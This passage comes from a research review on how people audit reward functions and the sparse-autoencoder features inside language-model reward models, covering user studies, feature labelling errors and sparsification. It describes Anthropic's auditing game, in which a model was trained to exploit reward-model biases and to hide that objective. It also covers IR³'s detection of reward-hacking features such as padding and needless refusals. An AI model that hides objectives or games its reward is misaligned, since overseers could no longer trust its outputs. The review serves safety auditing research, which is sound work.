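These results seem to conflict with Lage and colleagues' finding that defining new concepts in a rule set slowed people down, but the tasks differed. Lage's participants had to apply each concept's definition to get the right answer, which added a step. In the grid task, a group replaced the separate rewards of its squares, and the map showed which squares belonged to it, so participants could plan a good route without working out any individual square's reward.

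If this explanation is right, abstraction saves an auditor work only when the task doesn't require the details inside the group. Someone who wants a rough idea of what a reward model values could read just "helpful, 2.5", but someone checking why a false answer won would have to read the group's definition as well as the original features. The two sets of experiments also may not conflict, since one measured response time and the other measured reported workload.

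Grouping features by reward can hide problems in an audit. Suppose the invented model also gives 0.8 points for citing a source, the same weight as for agreeing with the user. The method could well group the two, because their identical weights mean that grouping them causes no distortion. But an auditor should probably approve one and question the other, and a broad name such as "supportive" would make that difference harder to notice. The method preserves the model's rewards but has no information about whether they are appropriate. An auditor would be safer with groups based on meaning, or with a display that lists every member of a group next to the group's name.

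Sanneman and colleagues also found signs that abstraction works better for smooth reward functions than for irregular ones. On the distance grid, neighbouring squares have similar rewards, so the groups look like natural regions. Features of a written answer aren't arranged in a grid like this, and two that seem closely related, such as "confident" and "overconfident", may need opposite weights. The researchers suggest simplified explanations of language-model rewards as future work. They warn that their exact method may not scale to larger problems, although approximate versions exist.

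### Splitting a reward into types

Another way to explain an agent's choices is to show how much reward of each type it expects from each action. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course.

Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four areas to attack. Its reward had six types, such as damage to an enemy fort and damage to a friendly one. For each possible attack, the agent predicted how much future reward of each type it would receive, added up the six amounts, and chose the attack with the highest total. Some participants saw bar charts of these predicted rewards, some saw heat maps of what had influenced the predictions, some saw both, and some saw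 neither.

Each person predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and saw the explanation for each one only after predicting it. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw the reward bars gave better descriptions than people who didn't (p = 0.012). When the researchers compared the four groups separately, only the group that saw both displays did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

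Participants who saw the bars also rated the task's mental demand about half a standard deviation higher than those who saw only the heat maps. People with both displays reported more time pressure than the separate effects of the two displays would predict. On three of the 14 decisions, this group made the least accurate predictions, while people with no explanation made the most accurate.

One of these decisions shows how extra information could mislead people. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and a participant given no explanation chose that enemy because its health was lowest. A participant who saw both displays tried to combine the agent's health, which objects were enemies and how healthy those enemies were, and chose the wrong target. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for explanations when they need them, much as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues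 suggested for weights.

The bars did help people understand one strange habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. None of its six reward types was for damaging a tank. On all three decisions that involved an enemy tank, people who had seen the bars predicted better than those who hadn't. On one of them, 77% of participants were wrong, and about two thirds of those who were right had seen the bars. This is some evidence that a short list of reward types can help people work out the effects of a missing type. But the researchers didn't ask participants whether anything was missing, so a participant could predict the behaviour without seeing it as a fault in the reward.

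The agent also had a real fault. During training, it had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it had learned to predict penalties for this. It still predicted them after the random attacks had stopped, so the bars showed large losses from friendly damage even for many attacks on enemies. Only eight people described this problem. All eight had seen the bars, but more than 50 others who saw them didn't mention the problem. Most people who saw evidence of the false ages in the study by Kaur and colleagues didn't report it either.

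Combining two explanations can work better when each is small. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes experiments with simulated cars trained to have different preferences for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Lay people ranked these three preferences for each car. They saw either reward bars, what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action, or both. In two studies, people who saw both explanations understood the preferences better than people who saw only one.

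These participants had three types of reward to consider instead of six. Amitai and colleagues also limited each summary to four driving situations, after pilot studies showed that more situations made the task longer and more demanding. The bars showed why the car preferred an action, while the videos showed what the alternative would have led to. An auditor could use a similar pairing, with a table of contributions next to the two responses being compared.

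### Reading a reward function without help

Some experiments gave people the reward function. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, recruited 30 people online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Half saw a table of scores for a robot or self-driving car and chose which of three videos showed the behaviour those scores would produce. A table might give 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, so its table had room for 24 to 35 scores.

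The 15 participants chose the right video 91% of the time with the table and 93% of the time with a list of goals, which were facts for the robot to make true. The differences in accuracy, workload and time were not statistically significant, but most participants found the list of goals easier and more intuitive.

Experts did much worse on a different reading task. Muslimani and colleagues showed their 11 practitioners two reward functions for the food-and-water task and asked which better matched an expert's preferences. From the reward functions alone, participants chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. With the help of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, participants were right 93% of the time.

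After correcting for guesses, as with the results of Slack and colleagues, the lay people seem to have worked out about 87% of their answers and the practitioners only 30%. The practitioners had far fewer numbers to read, since each reward function depended only on hunger and thirst. But they had to predict how rewards would add up over 200 steps with random bouts of thirst, and the researchers deliberately included reward functions that looked sensible one step at a time. Nothing in the lay people's tasks was random, and the wrong videos may have been easy to rule out.

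Six of the practitioners spent longer when they had only the reward functions, yet chose worse than they did with help, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their difficulty. Average workload, on a scale of 1 to 7, was 3.19 with the functions alone and 1.96 with the coefficient. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen. An auditor likewise has to guess what a system will learn from its scores.

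In the other half of the study by Rani and colleagues, 15 people watched a behaviour and wrote a reward table that would produce it. They got 47% of the tables right, and more than three quarters of the correct ones contained more scores than necessary. Only one table in 45 was both correct and as short as possible. Writing rewards was also harder than writing goals, with an average workload of 12.7 out of 20 compared with 9.4. Some of a reward function's length may therefore come from how people write it, and an auditor has to read the unnecessary scores too.

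### Explaining only part of the reward

An explanation can be shorter if it covers only the features in doubt. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the features it misunderstands, and a person then demonstrates the task to correct it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives people a similar explanation before asking which of two movements they prefer. Both studies judge the explanations largely by the reward function the robot learns afterwards. This is a good test of how well people teach the robot, but someone can teach it well without being able to find a fault in its reward function.

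Examples can replace a list of features. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Calvante Siebert, 2024) proposes showing a viewer two short sequences of behaviour that start from the same situation, along with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the viewer can guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

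Their method finds useful pairs of sequences by scoring each pair on six criteria. The two sequences should earn very different rewards but otherwise be similar, and they should start where the choice of action matters. They should also be short, realistic and different from earlier examples. The researchers tested the method on a reward function learned from demonstrations of rescuing people from a burning building.

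Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a neural network in place of human viewers. They trained the network on the pairs, then checked how well it predicted rewards for new behaviour. Its predictions improved but weren't perfect, which shows that the pairs contained usable information about the reward function. The test didn't establish that a person could extract that information, especially since the network learned from many more pairs than an auditor would want to watch.

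A similar method for language models could search for pairs of answers that differ slightly but get very different scores. Such pairs might show that the reward function puts too much weight on length or flattery. They would be less likely to show that it leaves out a feature such as overconfidence, because answers that differ only in that feature get equal scores. An auditor would also have to search for answers that differ in some important way but get nearly equal scores.

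## The features inside language-model reward models

Someone auditing a language-model reward model might receive a list of 32 features or a dictionary of more than 65,000, usually with labels that another language model wrote. Several research groups have published such features since 2025. None of the projects compared here had people use the features to find a fault in a reward model, but the published examples show what an auditor would have to read and how it could mislead them.

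### From a response to a score

Zhang and colleagues built their reward model, SARM, from a Llama 3 language model. It scores a response in four steps:

1. The prompt and response go through the first half of the language model, which produces a long list of numbers describing its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). SARM leaves out the later layers.
2. The sparse autoencoder turns this list into one value for every feature in its dictionary.
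3. It keeps the largest values (up to 192 in the most accurate version) and sets the rest to zero.
4. A final layer computes the weighted sum of the active features.

An auditor could check this sum line by line, as in the invented reward model. But the autoencoder learned these features from about a billion tokens of general web text, and nobody chose them the way a person might choose "facts correct" or "polite". Zhang and colleagues then froze the autoencoder and trained the earlier layers and the weights on about 80,000 human preferences. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the features will match concepts people want.

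Building the score from features didn't make it less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the best version of SARM scored 73.6, while Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model of similar origin, scored 71.8. In a smaller version of SARM, the overall score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9 as the number of active features rose from 48 to 240. A developer could therefore reduce the number of features contributing to each score with little loss of accuracy.

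### One published feature

Zhang and colleagues published about a dozen features, including this one:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Feature number | 17289 |
| Label | Harmful actions and advice |
| Weight | −0.000877 |
| Texts that activate it | Advice to delete evidence of hacking; an advertisement for credit card theft; encouragement to commit suicide |

GPT-4o wrote the explanation behind the label after reading texts that activated the feature. Zhang and colleagues considered the dictionary too large to interpret by hand.

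A feature's contribution to the score is its weight times its value, and the entry doesn't include the value. With a weight of −0.000877, a value of 1,000 would take 0.877 points off the score, and a value of 10 would take off less than 0.01. From the label and weight alone, an auditor can see that SARM penalises harmful advice but not whether the penalty is big enough to stop a harmful answer from scoring highest.

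Comparing weights can also mislead an auditor. Feature 13950, "Derogatory and offensive", has a weight of −0.000828, almost the same as the weight for harmful advice. SARM may still penalise one much more than the other if that feature usually takes much higher values. The auditor would need to see each feature's typical values next to its weight.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety questions and barely changed for other answers. They had found the feature by comparing its activity on preferred and rejected answers, so this result doesn't show that a person reading labels could have picked it out.

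### Shorter lists

Other projects select a few features for a particular purpose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, compared how often each feature was active on good and bad answers, then kept the 128 features most associated with good answers and the 128 most associated with bad ones. SparseRM measures how strongly the language model's internal state points in the direction of each feature, so almost all 256 have a non-zero value on every response.

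SparseRM feeds those 256 values into a small neural network instead of adding them up, so the features have no fixed weights. They also form 32,640 possible pairs that might interact. An auditor would get a manageable list of features but no readable formula for how they combine into a reward.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, left an existing reward model as it was and looked inside it for features related to safety. Their dictionary has 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They ranked the features by the score

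s = (a − b) / (a + b + C)

Here a is a feature's total activity on preferred answers, b is its total activity on rejected answers, and C is the average of a + b across all features. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 90 and 10 scores 80/200 = 0.4. A feature with totals of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same nine-to-one ratio but scores only 0.8/101, or about 0.008. C therefore keeps rarely active features from reaching the top of the list.

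GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 rated highest. The list shows which features distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, but not how much each adds to the reward.

The 32 features were still useful for cleaning data. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of training comparisons with the lowest scores on these features, the larger reward model's accuracy on safety questions rose from 94.9% to 96.5%. Nobody had to read the comparisons, so this takes less work than having a person search for bad annotations.

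In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) study the case where the auditor can't see the reward model. They collect answers from a language model before and after training, then teach a new network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five. The network's scores approximate the reward used in training, and a sparse autoencoder splits them into features.

To find suspicious features, Beigi and colleagues use examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task well. They compare each feature's contribution on these examples with its usual contribution:

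H = (average on hacked examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation

If a feature usually contributes 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but contributes 0.9 on hacked examples, its H is 3. The method flags features that raise the reward on hacked examples and have H above 2.

Beigi and colleagues' method flagged 22 features for padded answers and 19 for needless refusals. They sorted these 41 features into seven families, which are much easier to review. One family has eight features for verbose elaboration, and another has six for restating the same point. But the method requires examples of the fault, about 100 to 500 by the researchers' estimate, so it's better for investigating a suspected problem than for finding an unexpected one.

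### Features from preference data

An auditor can also examine the human preferences that a reward model learns from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turned each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two embeddings. This gave 32 features for each of seven datasets, with about four active on an average pair. Adding more features made the list more repetitive and hardly improved predictions.

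On LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's estimated win rate by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. An auditor can judge whether a reward model ought to learn either preference. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* also supports short lists of features, reporting that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal across six datasets.

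Movva and colleagues noticed that votes against refusals on LMArena often favoured toxic answers. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. The researchers read a feature, judged it to be a problem and repaired the data, but they didn't measure how reliably other people could do the same.

The table compares the five approaches. Each project measured accuracy differently, so the figures in that column aren't comparable between rows.

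| Approach | Dictionary | Features selected | Active features | Accuracy | Who or what wrote the labels | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM, best version | 65,536 | No fixed selection | Up to 192 per response | 73.6; ordinary model 71.8 | GPT-4o | None |
| SparseRM | Not stated | 256 | Almost all 256 per response | 94.4% on safety data; 94.7% using the full internal state | Neuronpedia, a public library of feature descriptions | None |
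| SAFER | 16,384 | 32 | Up to 64 per sentence | Leaves the ordinary model unchanged | GPT-4o | People rated 500 features for relevance to safety |
| IR³ | Not stated | 22 for padding, 19 for refusals | Not stated | Agrees with the ordinary model on 84–88% of pairs | GPT-4o | None |
| What's In My Human Feedback? | 32 per dataset | Those whose labels pass a test | About 4 per pair | 0.672; ordinary model 0.766; guessing 0.5 | GPT-5 | Three researchers rated 47 features |

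### Labels that misdescribe their features

In the invented reward model, "polite" means politeness by definition, but a sparse autoencoder's features have no names until someone interprets them, and that interpretation can be wrong.

SARM's feature 60427 is labeled "Ethical considerations" and has a positive weight. The published texts that activate it include a warning about asking for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions. An auditor who relies on the label may therefore approve a reward for polite closing lines.

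The feature that SAFER ranks highest, number 1472, has a label that seems to conflict with its score. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score is 0.59, and by the formula above, a positive score means that the feature is more active on the preferred answers, which are supposed to be the safer ones. Perhaps the feature responds to any discussion of harm, including refusals that name it. An auditor who trusted the label would conclude that the reward model favours harmful answers.

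Such errors are easy to make when a language model labels a feature using only texts that activate it. The label "ethical considerations" might fit all of those texts, but also thousands of others that don't activate the feature. IR³ is particularly prone to this problem because GPT-4o labels its suspicious features using only hacked examples. A feature labeled "verbose elaboration" might be just as active on answers that are long because the question requires it.

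For two of its three language models, SparseRM uses a dictionary built for a version that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This could also introduce errors, because a label may describe how a feature behaves in a slightly different model. Earlier tests suggested, however, that one of these dictionaries also works well on the instruction-trained version.

One way to check a label is to predict a feature's activity from the label alone. Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini read each label and decide which answer in a pair showed the feature more strongly. They kept the label if these decisions correlated significantly with the feature's actual values across 300 pairs. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, assuming the correction for multiple tests covers all 32 features. So a label that passes could still be a poor guide to any particular answer. The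 test also used only pairs on which the feature was active, so it couldn't detect labels that were too broad. Movva and colleagues treat the labels as a starting point and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values.

Shi and colleagues checked some of this work by showing people and GPT-4o the texts that activated 500 randomly chosen features and asking them to rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The ratings were identical for over 80% of features and never differed by more than two points. This shows that GPT-4o interprets the texts much as people do, but not whether the texts represent the feature fairly, since both saw the same ones.

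*C²R* (2026) reports a similar check on an ordinary language model's features. Three people repeated the process of labelling features and predicting their activity, making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini agreed with them 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. Again, agreement between people and a language model doesn't show that either was right about the feature.

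Sorting labels into broad categories introduces further errors. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) automatically sorted features into groups such as "style" and "alignment" (which covers ideas like honesty and safety). Agreement with manual sorting ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Ferrao and colleagues trained a small add-on that turns a language model's features up or down to satisfy human preferences. In the smaller model, switching off the add-on's changes to alignment features raised the training error from 2.58 to 2.63, while switching off its changes to style features raised it to 5.12. Preference training seems to have relied much more on presentation than on honesty or safety, though the exact gap depends on how well the features were sorted.

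Even a correct label may not warn an auditor about side effects. The label "list formatting", for example, gives no reason to expect that changing the feature would affect arithmetic. In the larger model, the add-on reduced the score on a mathematics test from 75.7 to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that features used to satisfy preferences are entangled with features needed for mathematics.

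### The part of a score outside the dictionary

A list of features can be perfectly labelled and still omit part of what determines the score. The best measurement of this gap comes from Movva and colleagues, who compared their features with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so an auditor who saw only the features would miss whatever produced the other third.

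The 32 features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, so the full embeddings must have captured only about 80% of the reward model's improvement (0.67/0.84). About 20 of the missing 33 percentage points were therefore lost before the dictionary was built, and the other 13 were lost in the reduction to 32 features. A longer list of features could recover at most those 13 points.

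The embeddings probably miss factual correctness. Movva and colleagues say embeddings are unlikely to encode it, and they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. An auditor using this method on the invented reward model might see features for length and agreement but none for facts. The method also removes the effect of length before estimating the other preferences, so someone looking for a length bias would have to turn that step off.

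Annotators' explanations of their choices can also help show what the features miss. A language model compared 5,000 such explanations from one dataset with the features active on the same pairs and found a match for 60.4% of them. Random inactive features matched only 33.3%, so the active features do capture some of the reasons annotators gave. About four in ten explanations had no match, perhaps because a feature was missing or because the explanation was brief or inaccurate.

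With IR³, some of the loss comes from having to reconstruct the reward. The reconstruction disagrees with the real reward model on 12% to 16% of pairs, depending on the reward model tested. If a fault mainly affects those pairs, an auditor could study every feature carefully and never find it. The dictionary then approximates the reconstruction, which may add more error.

SARM avoids this problem in its final step because its features produce the whole score. Part of a score may still come from rarely active features that have no label. The auditor can at least see that an unlabelled feature contributed, for example, 0.3 points and ask for the texts that activate it, which isn't possible when the missing part lies outside the dictionary.

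High accuracy doesn't prove that the selected features are the important ones. Liu, Li and colleagues replaced SparseRM's 256 chosen directions with random ones, which have no meaning to a reader. Accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.0% on one safety dataset and from 93.6% to 90.7% on questions about truthfulness. A small neural network can apparently be nearly as accurate with almost any 256 measurements of the model's internal state. A reported accuracy of 94% therefore gives an auditor little evidence that the labels explain the score.

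### Starting from words

Some methods start from a written description of a feature and then measure it, which changes where the errors occur. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in a pair, then condensed the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. The language model compared options on each dimension, and the researchers fitted a direction in the embeddings to those comparisons. Every dimension has a readable name, but the fitted direction may not measure it well.

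These dimensions also leave out a lot. They captured 14% to 17% of the variation between options for moral dilemmas, films and wines. For language-model responses, 15 dimensions captured 6%, while the best possible set of 15 directions would have captured about 43%. Much of the variation may have nothing to do with what people prefer, so 6% isn't the share of preferences explained. The lower figure still suggests that language-model responses are harder to describe with a few named qualities than films are.

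Written rubrics take the same approach further, since each criterion is also the instruction that the grader follows. The lists can still be long. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation. PaperBench, an OpenAI test of whether AI agents can reproduce research papers, has 8,316 criteria for 20 papers, or about 416 per paper. Both are tests rather than training rewards, but they show how many criteria a complex task can need.

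A clear criterion doesn't guarantee consistent grading. On HealthBench, doctors sometimes disagreed about whether a response met a criterion, and in five of seven subject areas, GPT-4.1's grades matched doctors' grades better than the average doctor's did. An auditor who disagrees with a grade may have found a grading error or an ambiguous criterion. A rubric's weighted criteria account for the whole reward if the developer uses the rubric score alone, but not if the developer adds it to an ordinary reward model's score, as Mu and colleagues did.

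### How much people have tested

Most of the human evidence comes from people rating features. In a study by Movva and colleagues, three machine-learning researchers judged 47 features that predicted preferences. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. A feature can seem helpful without helping anyone find a fault, as happened with the heat maps and charts in earlier debugging studies.

Wojtowicz and colleagues had people correct a preference model. In two experiments, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. After each choice, participants could see a plain-language description of what the model had inferred about their preferences, and confirm or change it. These corrections could improve the model's predictions of unseen choices. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

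This is good evidence that people can use a short list of labelled preferences. But the participants were correcting statements about themselves, one choice at a time, and they knew the right answers. An auditor has to decide what a reward model should prefer on behalf of many users, and can't settle that from their own preferences.

The closest thing to a full audit is an auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers taught a language model about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever reward models would supposedly score highly, including things the training hadn't rewarded. Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

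The three teams that discovered the hidden objective could examine the model's internals and its training data. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to get the model to reveal the objective in conversation. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Access seems to have mattered, but with four teams and several tools in use at once, the result doesn't show how much the autoencoder features contributed. The teams also studied the trained language model, not the reward model, so they investigated the consequences of faulty rewards and didn't have to judge a list of weights.

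Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in about 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Using agents makes such an audit easier to repeat, but these success rates don't measure how many features a person could have checked.

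## When fewer features help the auditor

A developer can make a long list of features easier to audit by shortening it, which researchers call sparsification. There are three ways to do this, and only one removes features from the reward.

### Three ways to cut features

A developer can train a sparse reward model, in which most weights are zero, and use it to train the system, or keep a dense model, with many non-zero weights, and show the auditor a sparse summary that lists a few of its features. A sparse autoencoder uses sparse activation, in which a different handful of features is active on each response.

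| Method | What it reduces | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model | Features with non-zero weights | The list of features the developer could have used |
| Sparse summary | Features on the auditor's screen | The whole reward |
| Sparse activation | Active features on one response | The dictionary and the number of weights |

The best-known way to train a sparse model is the lasso, which adds a charge for the total size of the weights. For a reward model, training would minimise

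loss + λ(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

The loss measures how badly the model fits the annotators' choices, and λ sets how much each unit of weight adds to it. The part in brackets is the L1 penalty. In the invented reward model it comes to 6.5, so a λ of 0.1 would add 0.65 to the loss. The amount added per unit is the same for small and large weights, so if a feature improves the fit by less than that amount per unit, its weight goes to exactly zero.

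The penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't set to zero. In the simplest case, with unrelated features on a common scale and a squared-error loss, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. A cut of 0.5 would turn the invented model's weights of 2.0, 3.0, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3 into 1.5, 2.5, 0, 0.3 and 0. The weight on correct facts would go from less than four times the weight on agreeing with the user (3.0 against 0.8) to more than eight times (2.5 against 0.3). An auditor who judges exchange rates like this one therefore needs to see the weights after the cut.

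Sparse activation often uses top-k selection, which keeps the k largest feature values on a response:

TopK(z)i = zi if zi is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise

The reward model of Zhang and colleagues limits how many features are active at a time, with k = 192. As Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) explain in *Feature Hedging*, an autoencoder can instead use an L1 penalty, which applies to the feature values. "Trained with an L1 penalty" can therefore mean that a model has few weights to review, if the penalty applies to the weights, or only that few features are active at a time, if it applies to the feature values.

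### Pruning the invented model

If a developer drops the two features with the smallest weights, length (0.4) and politeness (0.3), response A's score falls from 6.1 to 5.0. The score of response B, which is 600 words long, falls from 5.5 to 2.8. A's lead grows from 0.6 to 2.2, so its chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula rises from 65% to 90%.

If the developer deploys the pruned model, the length fault is gone, because B scores 2.8 however much it is padded. But if the pruned table only summarises the full model, the fault is still there and the auditor can't see it. At 800 words, B beats A by 6.3 to 6.1 in the full model, while the summary still shows A ahead by 2.2.

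Even in the deployed model, the fault is gone only if the developer doesn't change the other weights. Refitting them to the same comparisons could bring some of it back, because the annotators preferred longer answers. If answers that agree with the user are 100 words longer on average, the agreement feature can partly substitute for length, and its weight could rise from 0.8 to about 1.2.

Choosing features by weight is also a problem because a weight depends on the feature's units. Length has a weight of 0.4 per hundred words. Measured in thousands of words, it would have a weight of 4.0, the largest in the model, and would be kept. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) therefore puts all features on a common scale before applying the penalty.

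Even after scaling, a feature's weight is different from its contribution to a particular score. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the invented example, with B at 600 words. Each rule keeps three of the five features.

| Keep the features with the largest | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts, answers the question, agreement | Length, politeness |
| Contributions to B's score | Length, answers the question, agreement | Facts, politeness |
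| Differences in contribution between A and B | Facts, length, agreement | Answers the question, politeness |

Length has the second-smallest weight but makes the largest contribution to B's score. The second rule keeps length but drops facts, because B's false answer contributes zero. The third rule drops only the features that add the same amount to both responses, so the remaining differences, 3.0 for facts, −1.6 for length and −0.8 for agreement, still add up to A's full lead of 0.6.

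An auditor who wants to know why one response beat another should therefore get the third kind of summary. That summary doesn't justify approving the whole model, though, because the list could be different for another pair of responses.

A summary could also include a row that totals the features it leaves out. If the auditor saw only the three largest weights, that row would show 1.1 for A and 2.7 for B. The auditor wouldn't know that length was one of the omitted features, but would learn that nearly half of B's score came from features they hadn't seen.

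### How people respond to shorter explanations

Researchers often treat a model with fewer parts as easier to understand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets, using measures like the number of parts in place of human judgement. In that comparison, methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train, so a developer may spend extra training time on sparsity without knowing whether it helps a reader.

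People tend to say that smaller models are clearer. Piltaver and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which 50 students compared pairs of models (decision trees and rule sets). The students found more complex models harder to understand on at least one of the two datasets. But the students were giving their opinions about clarity, and someone can find a model clear and still misunderstand it.

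An experiment that measured understanding points the other way. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. They varied two properties of the explanations:

- Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system.
- Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes.

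The recommender used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The most sound explanations showed a sample of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a single rule about one feature, such as loudness. The more complete explanations added details such as an overview of the whole process and more of the similar listeners whose tastes the system had used.

The researchers scored people's understanding of the recommender by subtracting their incorrect statements about it from their correct ones. People with the fullest explanations got three of the top four scores, although the researchers had expected those explanations to overload them. Most people with the medium version, which the researchers had expected to work best, scored near the bottom. Sound but incomplete explanations also produced some of the worst scores.

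People who saw the one-feature rules in an otherwise complete explanation were the most positive that the explanations were worth the effort, but this group also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant, who kept seeing loudness as the reason, said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that."

With only four or five people per group, these results are suggestive at best. They also don't show that an auditor needs a longer list of features, because everyone in the study saw the full list of song features, and the explanation of why the system chose a song didn't vary in completeness. The overview seemed to be what helped. Half of the people who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation.

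In the invented model, a summary table that lists three true weights and notes that two are missing is sound but incomplete. If the table also gives B's score as 2.8, it is unsound, because the real score is 5.5.

### Short lists of wrong features

In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) tested whether people trust a model more when its explanation is short. They used concept bottleneck models to identify bird species from named concepts, such as "black wings". The concepts came from a list of 312, and people had already recorded which ones appeared in each picture.

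Fifty people judged 30 pictures each. For every picture, they saw up to 70 concepts the model had used. Each concept's contribution was shown in green if it supported the model's answer and red if it opposed it. They then rated how likely the model was to be right, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). Panousis and Marcos called the average rating "trust" and compared it across eight models.

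| Property of the model | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Precision: share of displayed concepts that were really in the picture | 0.94 |
| Sparsity: share of the 312 concepts not in use | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Accuracy: share of birds identified correctly | −0.47 (not significant) |
| Clarity: a combined score for all three | 0.97 |

Clarity is the harmonic mean of the other three properties, so a low value for any one pulls it down sharply. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave a similar correlation with trust. People seem to have responded much more to whether the concepts were right than to how many there were. But sparser models also tended to be more precise, and eight models are too few to separate the two effects well.

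People's ratings of the models correlated negatively with accuracy. If people could tell from the concepts when a model was wrong, they should have rated the more accurate models higher. The study reports how much people trusted each model, not how often their judgements were correct. A short, sensible list could therefore make an auditor more confident in a reward model without making them better at catching its errors.

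Panousis and Marcos also tested a model limited to a fixed number of concepts per picture. The last two columns can be calculated from the precision.

| Concepts kept | Accuracy | Precision | Correct concepts shown | Wrong concepts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23% | 80% | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 34% | 75% | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 48% | 68% | 11 | 5 |
| 32 | 61% | 55% | 18 | 14 |
| 64 | 71% | 38% | 25 | 39 |

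A model limited to four concepts gives a clean explanation but usually misidentifies the bird. Letting the number of concepts vary by picture worked much better. The best such model used about 11 concepts on average and identified 77% of birds correctly, although only 54% of its concepts were right.

These models had learned their concepts from human annotations. Other models used a general vision–language model to detect concepts without such training, much as the autoencoder features in reward models are labeled only after they are learned. Even the top four concepts from these other models were right only 22% of the time. Shortening such a list leaves the auditor with fewer labels, but most of them are still wrong.

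### Patterns that a sparse model hides

Deploying a sparse model solves the problem of hidden features in the summary, but the training data can still shape the model in ways its short feature list doesn't show. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, using generalised additive models, which have one curve per feature. They compared a dense version of one method, which adjusts every feature's curve in turn, with a sparse version, which always adjusts the curve of whichever feature reduces the error most.

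One dataset covered reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida, and another covered income in the 1994 US census. The dense and sparse models were about equally accurate on both, but the dense models showed clear effects of race and gender, while the sparse ones showed little or none. Chang and colleagues explain that a sparse model can absorb a racial bias through related features, such as a postcode, and then appear unbiased. An auditor who saw only the sparse model would have no reason to ask about race.

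The sparse models also made larger prediction errors than the dense models for some small groups. The table shows the differences.

| Dataset and group | People | Extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, everyone | 6,172 | 0.49% |
| Reoffending, White | 2,103 | −0.02% |
| Reoffending, Asian | 31 | 6.48% |
| Reoffending, Native American | 11 | −2.26% |
| Income, everyone | 32,561 | 5.27% |
| Income, White | 27,816 | 5.17% |
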